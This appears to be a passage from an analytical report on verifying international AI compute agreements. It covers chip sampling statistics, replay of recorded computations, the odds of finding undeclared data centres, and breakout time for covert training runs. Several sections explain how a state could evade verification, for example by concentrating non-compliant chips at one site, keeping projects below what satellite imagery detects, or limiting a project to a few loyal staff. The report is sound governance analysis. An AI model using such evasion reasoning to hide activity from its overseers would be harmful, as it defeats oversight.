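The least realistic assumption is still that the chips keep fingerprints. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, and that many lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to upgrade. Millions more such chips have been added since then. Without fingerprints, inspectors can confirm that a chip exists but can't tell what it has been used for.

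Baker made a simpler estimate of the same kind. He assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, out of a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. For comparison, he estimated that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items in nuclear inventories and check 25,000 seals each year. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures, but they suggest that the workload would be comparable to that of nuclear safeguards.

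### Bad chips in one place

So far, the inspectors have drawn individual chips from the whole list, which requires a lot of travel. If a million chips are spread equally over 100 sites, a random sample of 300 chips will include chips from about 95 of them. Visiting three sites and checking 100 chips at each would be much cheaper, but the two samples can give very different results.

| Location of the 10,000 bad chips | 300 chips from the whole list | 100 chips at each of three random sites |
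|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 100 sites | 95% | 95% |
| Spread evenly over ten sites | 95% | 27% |
| All at one site | 95% | 3% |

If all the bad chips are at one of 100 sites, inspectors who visit three sites at random have a 3% chance of finding them. Checking 100 chips at each site tells the inspectors no more than checking one, because checks at the same site are not independent. The 300 checks therefore give about the same chance of detection as three independent checks.

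The same problem can arise within a site. Servers with H100s usually hold eight chips, so an inspector might find it convenient to check every chip in 38 servers, 304 chips in all. If the bad chips fill whole servers, the chance of finding any is only 32%. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would bring it back to 95%.

*Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, an international plant-health standard, accounts for clustering by using a different statistical distribution for pests that gather in part of a shipment. But that method requires an estimate of how strongly the pests cluster, and a state that intends to cheat can choose where to put its chips. A verifier should therefore avoid relying on any assumption about their location. Return requests help because sending in 300 chips from 95 sites costs little more than sending in 300 from three sites.

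### Dividing the list into groups

Another remedy is stratified sampling, in which the verifier divides the list into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The verifier might group the chips by site, owner or type.

The IAEA's manual recommends setting each group's sample size as if the whole violation had taken place in that group. This gives the intended detection probability however the violator splits the violation among the groups. If half of the missing material comes from each of two groups, the chance of a miss is about 22% in each. The chance of missing both is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, the same as if all of it had come from one group. In the example of 100 sites, the rule requires three chips from each site, so the total is still 300. If all the bad chips are at one site, the inspectors are certain to detect the violation.

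The rule also explains why auditing one company takes far fewer samples than auditing all the world's chips. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP on OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, Shavit's formula requires about 1,100 samples a month, compared with 12,600 for a stock of 20 million. In both cases the verifier samples about one chip in 1,600 each month. But if the verifier audits only OpenAI, the company could do most of a forbidden run on other companies' chips. Shavit therefore suggests that an international verifier treat all owners as one.

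When chips differ in speed, the verifier should check the faster ones more often. Suppose a violation takes 10,000 H100e and the verifier wants a 95% chance of detecting it in a mixed stock of a million chips.

| Chip | Number on the list | H100e per chip | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400,000 | 0.3 | 36 |
| H100 | 400,000 | 1 | 120 |
| B200 | 200,000 | 2.25 | 135 |

Each sample is proportional to the group's total computing power, and the three add up to 291. If the inspectors instead drew 291 chips from the whole list regardless of speed, a violator could take 4,444 B200s and the chance of detection would fall to 73%. The IAEA's manual derives nearly the same proportional samples by assuming that the diverter will choose the plan most likely to escape detection.

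The rule assumes that all items in a group are equal. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is rarely quite true of nuclear material. The assumption fits chips better, since chips of the same model have nearly the same speed.

Concentrated ownership would make much of the work easier. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so about 71% of a proportional sample would come from these five companies. The rest would come from many smaller owners and would probably cost more per chip to inspect. Huber found the same problem with inspecting satellites. He would need 11 of his 69 inspection spacecraft for just 67 satellites in awkward orbits, and he suggests checking those some other way, such as on the ground before launch.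 A verifier could also use a cheaper method for small owners, but it could not skip them, because a violator would then know where to put chips that broke the agreement.

### Replaying a sample of computations

The same formulas apply when the items on the list are computations instead of chips. Part of Plan A's verification scheme is meant to confirm that a data centre is running approved models and not training new ones. Devices on the network cables would record what goes into and out of each group of chips. A separate computer would then repeat a random selection of the recorded computations and check that the outputs match.

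Suppose this computer has 1% of the data centre's computing power, and repeating a computation takes ten times as much work as the original. It can then replay one computation in 1,000. An operator that carries out k forbidden computations escapes detection with probability 0.999^k. The chance of detection is 50% after 693 forbidden computations and 95% after about 3,000, regardless of how many permitted ones the data centre performs.

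Whether 3,000 is a small number depends on the size of each computation. A long answer from a large model might take 10^15 FLOP, so 3,000 of them would take 3 × 10^18 FLOP, far below any proposed training limit. If each recorded computation could take up to 10^22 FLOP, the total could reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The scheme therefore needs a cap on the size of each computation, just as chip sampling needs to allow for faster chips.

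Replay may reveal trade secrets to whoever controls the second computer. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting an operator prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model. Producing such a proof takes vastly more work than the computation itself. If each proof takes a million times as much work, and the operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it can prove only one output in a billion. It could then produce about three billion false outputs before the chance of detection reached 95%. Those outputs would hold 6 gigabytes of data at two bytes each, which may be tolerable, but 90 terabytes at 30 kilobytes each, which is enough for many copies of a large model.

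A chip may give slightly different results when it repeats the same calculation, so a verifier that replays computations must either accept small differences, which could hide false outputs, or require software that gives identical results every time. The verifier must also choose what to replay after the operator has committed to its outputs, because an operator that knew the selection in advance could behave honestly on only those computations.

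### Chips that are not on the list

Inspectors cannot find undeclared chips by sampling from the list of declared ones, however large the sample. Baker suggests that they could also pick chips at random in a server room and check whether their serial numbers are on the list. If 1% of the chips in the room are undeclared, 300 such checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only in rooms the inspectors can enter.

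A state that wants to cheat will presumably choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part. Suppose random sampling has a 95% chance of detecting the misuse of 10,000 declared chips, while other methods have a 30% chance of finding the same number at a secret site. The verifier could raise the first figure to 99% by checking 461 chips instead of 300, but the chance of catching a state that uses the secret site would still be 30%.

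## Estimating the chance of finding undeclared sites

The 30% chance of finding a secret site in that example was an assumption, because no sampling formula can supply such a figure. A verifier can estimate this chance from how often each kind of evidence has exposed similar things in the past, or from a trial in which analysts search for sites whose locations someone else already knows. Otherwise, the verifier has to rely on expert judgement.

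*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected state, need its approval, or depend on rules about advanced chips. Inspectors need a site's location as well as the state's approval, so the first sign of an undeclared site usually has to come from something other than an inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. But that conclusion is compatible with a wide range of detection probabilities, and few measurements exist to narrow the range for undeclared sites.

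### Satellite images, power and cooling

Satellite images are good for checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images showed unfinished foundations that month and steel still going up in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15.

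In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images work well for tracking construction but poorly for finding data centres at unknown locations. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, so satellites have many chances to photograph a new one during construction. Images provide much less evidence of a data centre that was finished before the agreement began.

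The study mainly covers sites with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW), because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings with no distinctive features. Colossus has about 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 50 MW site holds about 33,000 chips, four times the 8,300 H100e needed for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP. A site with 8,300 chips would draw about 12 MW, well below the range the study mainly covers. Imagery alone therefore gives little assurance that nobody is secretly training at that scale.

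Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images and uses the counts to estimate electrical power. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. For Colossus, Epoch AI's estimates run from about 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is 133,000 to 333,000 chips. Analysts can use such a rough estimate to identify a giant data centre, but not to tell whether a declared one holds 10,000 extra chips.

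Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly objected in 2024 that analysts can hardly tell the number of chips, their type or their power use from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images still provide independent evidence of construction and a broad estimate of capacity. Both are probably right, since a verifier looking for a large undeclared site needs much less precision than one counting chips.

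The closest thing to a detection rate for satellite imagery comes from Epoch AI's map of large data centres, which in November 2025 covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. But the map was at an early stage, and the small research group that made it also used building permits and company statements. An intelligence agency with better satellites might find a much larger share of ordinary data centres and still be poor at finding one that a state was trying to hide.

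A government could test what share of data centres its analysts find. For example, it could give them images of a region that contains 20 data centres, without the addresses, and count how many they find and how many warehouses they mistake for data centres. If they found six, the measured detection rate would be 30%, but with so few sites the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The result would also apply only to sites like those in the test.

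### Trade records, insiders and intelligence

Trade and financial records have a better-documented success rate, at least for chips. By the end of 2025, indictments and press investigations had exposed about 45% of chip smuggling to China, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of the total. The share ranges from 18% to nearly all across the estimate's 90% interval.

The 45% is only partly measured, because the estimated total depends on a guess about what share was exposed. A verifier should expect to find sites at a lower rate, since evidence that a company diverted chips may not show where they ended up.

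The most detailed evidence on whistleblowers comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which uses a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 67% first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But in the 19 cases of ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, and in about a quarter of them it lasted eight years or more.

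These cases can't provide a hit rate, because the sample includes only people who came forward and succeeded. Thirty exposed wrongs would be a 75% hit rate if there were 40 similar wrongs in total, but 1% if there were 3,000. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation and say that unreported cases often never become public.

The sample does show that secrecy rules don't always stop people from reporting, since intelligence was the most common industry, with 20% of the cases. But employers retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and four of the 30 received death threats. Since 73% of the cases occurred in the United States, the sample is a poor guide to how many people would report a secret military project in China.

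Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence are. They think the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, while that of interviews depends on how well those people can lie.

The history of nuclear weapons offers a rough test of how well intelligence finds covert programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear covert efforts that other countries have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Nobody knows how many they missed. Even if they missed none, four out of four is weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a search with only a 47% chance of finding each programme would find all four 5% of the time. Iraq's programme was also discovered late,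 and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons after its programme was found.

### Five sources with a shared weakness

If the sources are independent, the verifier misses a site only when every one of them misses it. The combined detection probability is therefore

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where each p is one source's chance of finding the site. Suppose satellite images, power data, trade records, whistleblowers and intelligence each have a 30% chance of finding a site within a year. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 83%.

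Modellers can represent concealment by lowering each source's chance. If concealment cuts the 30% to 15%, the combined figure falls from 83% to 56%.

If any project that evades one source also evades the others, five sources are no better than one, and the combined chance of detection is 30%. The true chance is probably between that and the figure for independent sources, because some secret projects are harder to find than others. In each row of the next table, a single source finds 30% of projects on average.

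| Each source's chance of finding a project | Chance that at least one of five finds it |
|---|---|
| 30% for every project | 83% |
| 10% for half of projects, 50% for the rest | 69% |
| 0% for half of projects, 60% for the rest | 49% |
| 30%, and all five succeed or fail together | 30% |

Satellite images and estimates of power use are likely to miss the same small sites because both work best on large ones. Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence all depend on someone with inside knowledge who is willing to talk, so all three become less effective if a state limits a project to a few loyal people. Customs data and company accounts may come from the same invoices, in which case they count as one source.

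For undeclared sites, the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" may provide the equivalent of only two or three independent sources. Three of the six rely on people. Two others, network taps and power sensors, have to be installed at a site, so they can't reveal one that nobody knows about.

One source can also make another more effective. Analysts may learn from a tip which building to photograph, so imagery that rarely finds a data centre unaided can quickly confirm one. An intelligence agency may learn from a photograph whose staff to approach. The formula leaves this out, so it can understate the combined chance of detection as well as overstate it.

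### What silence and alarms are worth

A verifier that finds nothing still has to estimate the chance that a secret site exists. Bayes' rule combines the verifier's earlier estimate, called the prior, with the chance of finding nothing if there is a site and the chance of finding nothing if there isn't.

If 100 of 1,000 states in the same position have a secret site, the prior probability that any one of them has a site is 10%. If monitoring has an 80% chance of finding each site, it finds 80 and misses 20. It also finds nothing in the 900 states that have no site. Of the 920 states where monitoring finds nothing, about 2% (20 states) have a secret site.

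If monitoring had only a 30% chance of detecting an undeclared site, finding nothing would lower the probability that one exists from 10% to about 7%. A verifier that greatly overestimates its monitoring will therefore be too reassured by finding nothing.

Suppose that monitoring also raises a false alarm for 5% of the honest states, which is 45 of the 900. With the 80 correct findings, that makes 125 alarms, of which 64% are real. If the prior were only 1%, 14% of alarms would be real.

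A second alarm from an independent source with the same error rates would raise the probability from 64% to about 97%. If the second source had only repeated the first one's evidence, the probability would stay at 64%. The verifier therefore needs to know where each report came from before treating the two as confirmation.

Using more sources also creates more false alarms. Suppose each of the five independent sources has a 30% chance of finding a real site and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and the prior is again 10%. The verifier can act when any source raises an alarm, or wait until at least two do.

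| Rule | Detection probability | False alarm probability | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source | 83% | 23% | 29% |
| At least two sources | 47% | 2% | 70% |

If the verifier acts on an alarm from a single source, it has an 83% chance of detecting a secret site, but most alarms are false. Waiting for a second source makes an alarm much more credible, but the verifier then misses more than half of the secret sites. A sensible verifier would probably use both rules, asking questions after one alarm and making an accusation only after a second source confirms it.

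That may not be enough if a government has to make a drastic decision quickly. One critic of AI Futures Project's Plan A points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar gives a clear signal of a missile launch, and each side knows the other can see it. Evidence of danger from AI would depend on experts who often disagree. The critic objects to threats to destroy the other side's data centres, which would be very hard to justify on a 29% or even a 70% chance that the alarm is real.

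### Finding a project that is already running

The chance of discovery depends on how large a project is, how many people know about it and how long it lasts. If each of n insiders has an independent chance q of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within t years is

1 − (1 − q)^(n × t).

The table assumes that q is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration.

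| People who know | Within one year | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

By this formula, 100 people over ten years are as likely to expose the project as 1,000 people over one year. The estimate for the larger project is probably too high, because its staff don't decide independently. They work under the same threats and may all believe that the project is justified. Many may also know too little to recognise a violation.

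A project with more chips needs more electricity and cooling, and the state has to obtain more equipment for it. A long project may also need replacements for failed chips, which gives investigators another chance to notice its purchases. Size and duration therefore affect several sources at once, and a verifier shouldn't assume the same 30% for a project of 1,000 chips as for one of 100,000.

Plan A's estimate of how many chips China could hide covers only the period before the deal begins. Plan A is more optimistic about the period afterwards, when it considers it very likely that somebody would detect a running covert project of about 500,000 H100e. It is more confident about 2040. It predicts that by then, lie detectors and AI auditing that protects the privacy of the data it checks will make it possible to be very confident that no such project exists.

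AI Futures Project calls these two technologies potential "silver bullets" and wants to speed up work on both. Reliable lie detectors would greatly improve interviews, but they could also make the verifier dependent on a single technology. If the detectors had an unknown flaw, every interview might fail in the same way.

In the discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, a critic who would rather dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%. This is a personal judgement about a world in which governments have already destroyed their chip factories, and the critic doesn't say what period it covers. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A 70% chance over ten years would be only about 11% a year.

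The same critic doubts that the United States or China would attempt such a project, because both would be afraid of AI and of being caught. Another participant replies that both have a reason to cheat, because either could gain power by building a stronger AI than the deal allows. They disagree about the prior probability of such a project, which greatly affects how much reassurance the verifier can take from detecting nothing. If the verifier would have a 70% chance of detecting a project that existed, and detects nothing, a prior of 5% falls to less than 2%, while a prior of 50% falls only to 23%.

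### When AI helps both to hide and to search

A detection probability may also change while an agreement is in force, because AI could help states hide programmes and help others find them. Allison and Herzog model both effects for nuclear weapons, with starting scores of 20 for concealment and 50 for detection. Concealment improves smoothly towards a ceiling of 120 as commercial technology advances. Detection improves in occasional jumps, since governments have tended to upgrade their monitoring only after a crisis.

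The model turns these scores into a probability:

detection probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)),

where the gap is the concealment score minus the detection score. The 0.1 means that there is always at least a 10% chance of discovery. When detection is 10 points ahead, the formula gives 98%. It gives 55% when the scores are equal and 12% when concealment is 10 points ahead. A modest change in the balance can therefore take detection from nearly certain to unlikely.

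Allison and Herzog assume that states attempt a covert programme about once every 20 years. In one version of the model, attempts become up to four times as frequent when concealment is far ahead of detection. They also compare ordinary improvements in detection with a "moonshot", in which governments make three large upgrades within six years. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years.

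| Initial doubling time of concealment technology | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection helps a great deal in the slowest scenario. In the fastest, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the moonshot hardly matters unless states respond to the balance by making more attempts. This is because the moonshot raises the detection score only to 82, while concealment approaches 120. If the model had allowed detection to reach 130, detection would eventually have regained the lead. The pessimistic result therefore depends heavily on the assumed ceilings, which nobody has measured.

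Some of the other inputs are also doubtful. The paper supports its rate of attempts partly by counting programmes that came to light, which gives too low a rate if others stayed hidden. It also reports that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected programmes in the fastest scenarios, but its published formula gives a reduction of only about 6%.

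Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem and warn against treating it as a forecast. Its numbers don't apply to data centres, which leave different traces from uranium enrichment plants, but the general pattern may well apply. A verifier that estimates an 80% detection probability when a treaty is signed should reassess that figure every year or two, especially if the treaty allows AI to keep improving.

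AI may also make alarms less reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but will fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. If this noise raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% in the earlier example, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 64% to 31%, even if monitoring still found 80% of secret sites.

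## Covert training time against the time to detect and respond

Finding a secret data centre doesn't help if the state has already finished the forbidden model. Breakout time is the time a violator needs from the start of the violation to the capability the agreement forbids. The other side loses part of that time before it learns of the violation, and more while it checks the evidence, decides what to do and does it. It can respond in time only if

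delay to detection + delay to response < breakout time.

The response window is the breakout time minus the response delay. It is the period in which a finding still leaves time to act. In the earlier example, the covert run takes ten months and a rival needs four months to catch up, so the window is six months.

### The one-year breakout time in the Iran deal

Breakout time became a treaty target in the nuclear deal that Iran signed with the United States and five other powers in July 2015. The Obama administration estimated that Iran could then produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. It wanted to extend that time to at least a year for the next ten years.

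Officials could calculate the time because enriching uranium takes a known amount of work, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). One bomb's worth, 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment, takes about 5,400 SWU if the state starts from natural uranium. The deal let Iran keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which represents about 900 SWU of work already done. It also let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, each of which does roughly 0.9 SWU a year. The breakout time is therefore about

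(5,400 − 900) / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year.

Twice as many centrifuges would have halved the time, and a larger stock would also have shortened it, so the deal capped both.

This calculation covers only the uranium. Iran would have needed more time to build the weapon, so one year was a cautious estimate of the time to a bomb. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its known enrichment plants, where inspectors could come every day and would probably have noticed a breakout within weeks. That left most of the year for a response. Nobody could have calculated the breakout time for a secret plant of unknown size, and detection would probably have taken much longer. A covert AI project is more like the secret plant.

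### From chips to days

The calculation for a training run has the same form, with operations in place of SWU and chips in place of centrifuges:

time = operations needed / (chips × 10^15 per second × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same run takes 290 days on 10,000 H100s.

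| H100e in the project | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 660,000 | 11 hours | 4 days | 44 days |

The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips that smugglers had brought to China by the end of 2025. Those chips have many owners, and a government would have to gather or connect them before it could train anything at this speed.

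Berg and Ho (2025), at the same organisation, also assume 40% utilisation. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* estimates what the United States could train by the end of 2027 if it pooled its chips in one project. They expect the project to have about 27 million H100e, which by the formula above could perform 9 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure is about twice that, 2 × 10^29 FLOP, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic, which would also roughly halve the times in the table.

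A training run of 10^26 FLOP is now large by the standards of some frontier developers. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the US company that develops Claude. If one of those models took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a project with 10,000 H100s could match its training compute in about three months.

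To match the model, the project would need methods as good as Anthropic's as well as the same compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, says the company probably trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A state that needed three times as much compute for the same result would take nine months instead of three. McCandlish also warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

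OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan is interested but notes that loss leaves out whatever the later training adds. A verifier has a larger problem, because it can measure loss only for models it can test. It still has to estimate breakout time from chips for any project it hasn't found.

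### What one training run leaves out

The final training run is only part of developing a model. Developers first test methods on smaller models and collect or generate training data. After pre-training, they teach the model skills such as programming through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. The finished model also needs chips to run on.

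Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

Much of the other 98.6% pays for serving customers, which a covert project could skip. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a company uses 64% of its compute for research on more capable models and 19% for customers. If Anthropic's spending followed that pattern, its research budget for the quarter would pay for about 46 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Modellers could replace the illustration with company figures like those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace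 of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how Anthropic divides its compute.

A covert project would probably need far less than 46 times the compute of the final run, because it could copy published methods and would be developing only one model. If it needed ten times the compute of the final run, 100,000 H100s would take 290 days instead of 29, and 10,000 would take eight years. This multiple is at least as important as the number of chips, and much harder for a verifier to estimate. It would be lowest for a state that already had a model that was nearly good enough and needed only the last stage of training.

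Modellers should also avoid counting the same work twice. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that Anthropic has said its figure of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning. The multiple should then cover only experiments, failed runs and data.

Some of the work takes time however many chips a project has. Berg and Ho note that developers usually scale up through a series of experiments and "derisking runs", smaller runs that expose problems before the large one. They think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. If these steps take six months, a project with 100,000 H100s needs about seven months in total to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and doubling its chips saves only two weeks.

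Running the finished model adds less delay, since the chips that trained it can also run it. For each token (word fragment) it writes, a model does about two operations per active parameter (an internal number it uses at each step). In a forum reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that some recent Claude models have about 450 billion active parameters, which would mean 9 × 10^11 operations per token. At 10% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could generate about 1.1 million tokens a second, enough for 22,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. But the chips can't train a better model while they are running this one.

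### Findings per month

The delay to detection is uncertain, so a model needs a probability for each possible delay. The simplest assumption is that, while a violation continues, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. The chance of no finding in w months is then e^(−mw), and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−mw).

For a 90% chance of a finding within the window, mw has to be 2.3. With a one-month window, the verifier needs 2.3 findings a month, an average wait of 13 days. With a twelve-month window, 0.19 a month is enough, an average wait of just over five months.

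| Findings per month | Within one month | Within six months | Within twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 59% | 83% |
| 0.19 | 17% | 68% | 90% |
| 2.3 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

The first row is for one of the earlier sources, with a 30% chance of finding a site within a year. The second is for all five sources together, whose rates add because they are independent. Together they have an 83% chance of finding a site within a year, but only a 14% chance within a month.

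Suppose the other side needs three months to respond, which is faster than many governments have managed. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes 9.5 months, so it must be detected within the first 6.5 months. At 0.15 findings a month, the chance of that is 62%. The same run on 100,000 H100s takes one month, so even immediate detection would leave too little time to respond.

The detection rate probably rises with the size of the project. If it is proportional to the number of chips, doubling the chips doubles the rate and halves the breakout time, so the chance of finding the project before it finishes stays the same. But the response delay doesn't shrink, which leaves less time to detect the project early enough to respond. With 20,000 H100s, the rate is 0.3 a month but that window is only 1.8 months, and the chance of timely detection falls from 62% to 41%. In this model, a larger project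 is safer for the violator once it is running, but it may still be riskier overall because the verifier may notice the preparations.

A verifier that waits for a second finding to confirm the first needs a higher rate. With mw at 2.3, the chance of at least one finding within the window is 90%, but the chance of at least two is 67%. Raising the chance of at least two to 90% requires an mw of 3.9.

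The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant and, like the earlier formula for independent sources, that every project is equally easy to find.

### How a pause shortens the response window

Breakout time can shrink while both sides comply. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rivals that agree to stop making their AI more capable. The leader is six months ahead. Gan asks how long the follower would take to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused.

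In the model, the follower's own research adds a certain amount of capability, a, each month. The follower also learns from the leader, through channels such as published papers and copied methods, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. Gan calls this learning diffusion. If the gap starts at G, it initially shrinks by a + δG per month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and eventually depends almost entirely on its own research.

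If a and δ stay constant, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader stops. Gan takes a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project. These figures imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion provides roughly 80% of the follower's initial progress, and that δ is about 13% a month. At its initial speed, the follower would close the gap in six months, but because diffusion fades, 31% of the gap remains after six months and closing it takes another six.

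That catch-up time applies at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later has to close the same gap, but it starts with more chips.

The table gives Gan's catch-up times, which come from a fuller version of the model in which research also speeds up as capability rises. The other two columns show the results of applying the detection formula to these times, assuming the leader can respond at once.

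| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Chance of timely detection at 0.19 findings a month | Findings a month needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 90% | 0.19 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 86% | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 81% | 0.27 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 74% | 0.32 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 67% | 0.40 |

The simple formula gives a similar result. Doubling a reduces the catch-up time to 8.2 months, and doubling it again reduces it to 5.2.

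If the leader needs two months to respond, its window falls from 10 months at the start to 3.7 after two years, and the rate needed for a 90% chance of detection within that window rises from 0.23 to 0.62. A treaty that required detection within a year would become inadequate well before the two years were up. Gan gives the example of a follower that resumes in month 12 and is detected ten months later. The verifier has met the one-year standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before it was detected.

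The window is even shorter when the rivals are more equal. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and only its own research to rely on, catches up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and in 1.2 months after two years. If the rivals start level, a secret programme is ahead immediately, so the model needs a threshold for how large a lead would be decisive.

Gan also estimates that halving the rate of diffusion would add 2.9 months to the original twelve, and that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3. By these figures, protecting algorithms would gain more time than slowing the follower's acquisition of chips, although Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

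These times depend on judgements about quantities that nobody has measured. The lead and the initial catch-up time are taken from a scenario, and the diffusion rate is derived from them. The decline over time is better supported than any particular figure because it follows from assuming that compute grows while capability stays fixed. A treaty that also capped the number of chips would prevent most of this decline. Gan then adds payoffs and monitoring costs to work out when an agreement is worth keeping.

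### Why Plan A expects a decade or more

AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a much longer pause, and its estimate of breakout time, more than a decade, is far more reassuring. According to Astral Codex Ten, this estimate already assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden 1.5% of its compute and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Breakout time here means how long this AI would take to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and give China a decisive strategic advantage.

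The reasoning is that AI progress depends heavily on compute, and a covert project would have very little. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half for AI research and development.

How much slower the hidden project would be depends on how research speed grows with compute. Suppose a leading project with 20 million H100e would take 18 months, at full speed, to get from automating AI engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. The hidden project, with a fortieth of that compute, would take 60 years if research speed is proportional to compute. If speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the hidden project would be about six times slower and take nine and a half years.

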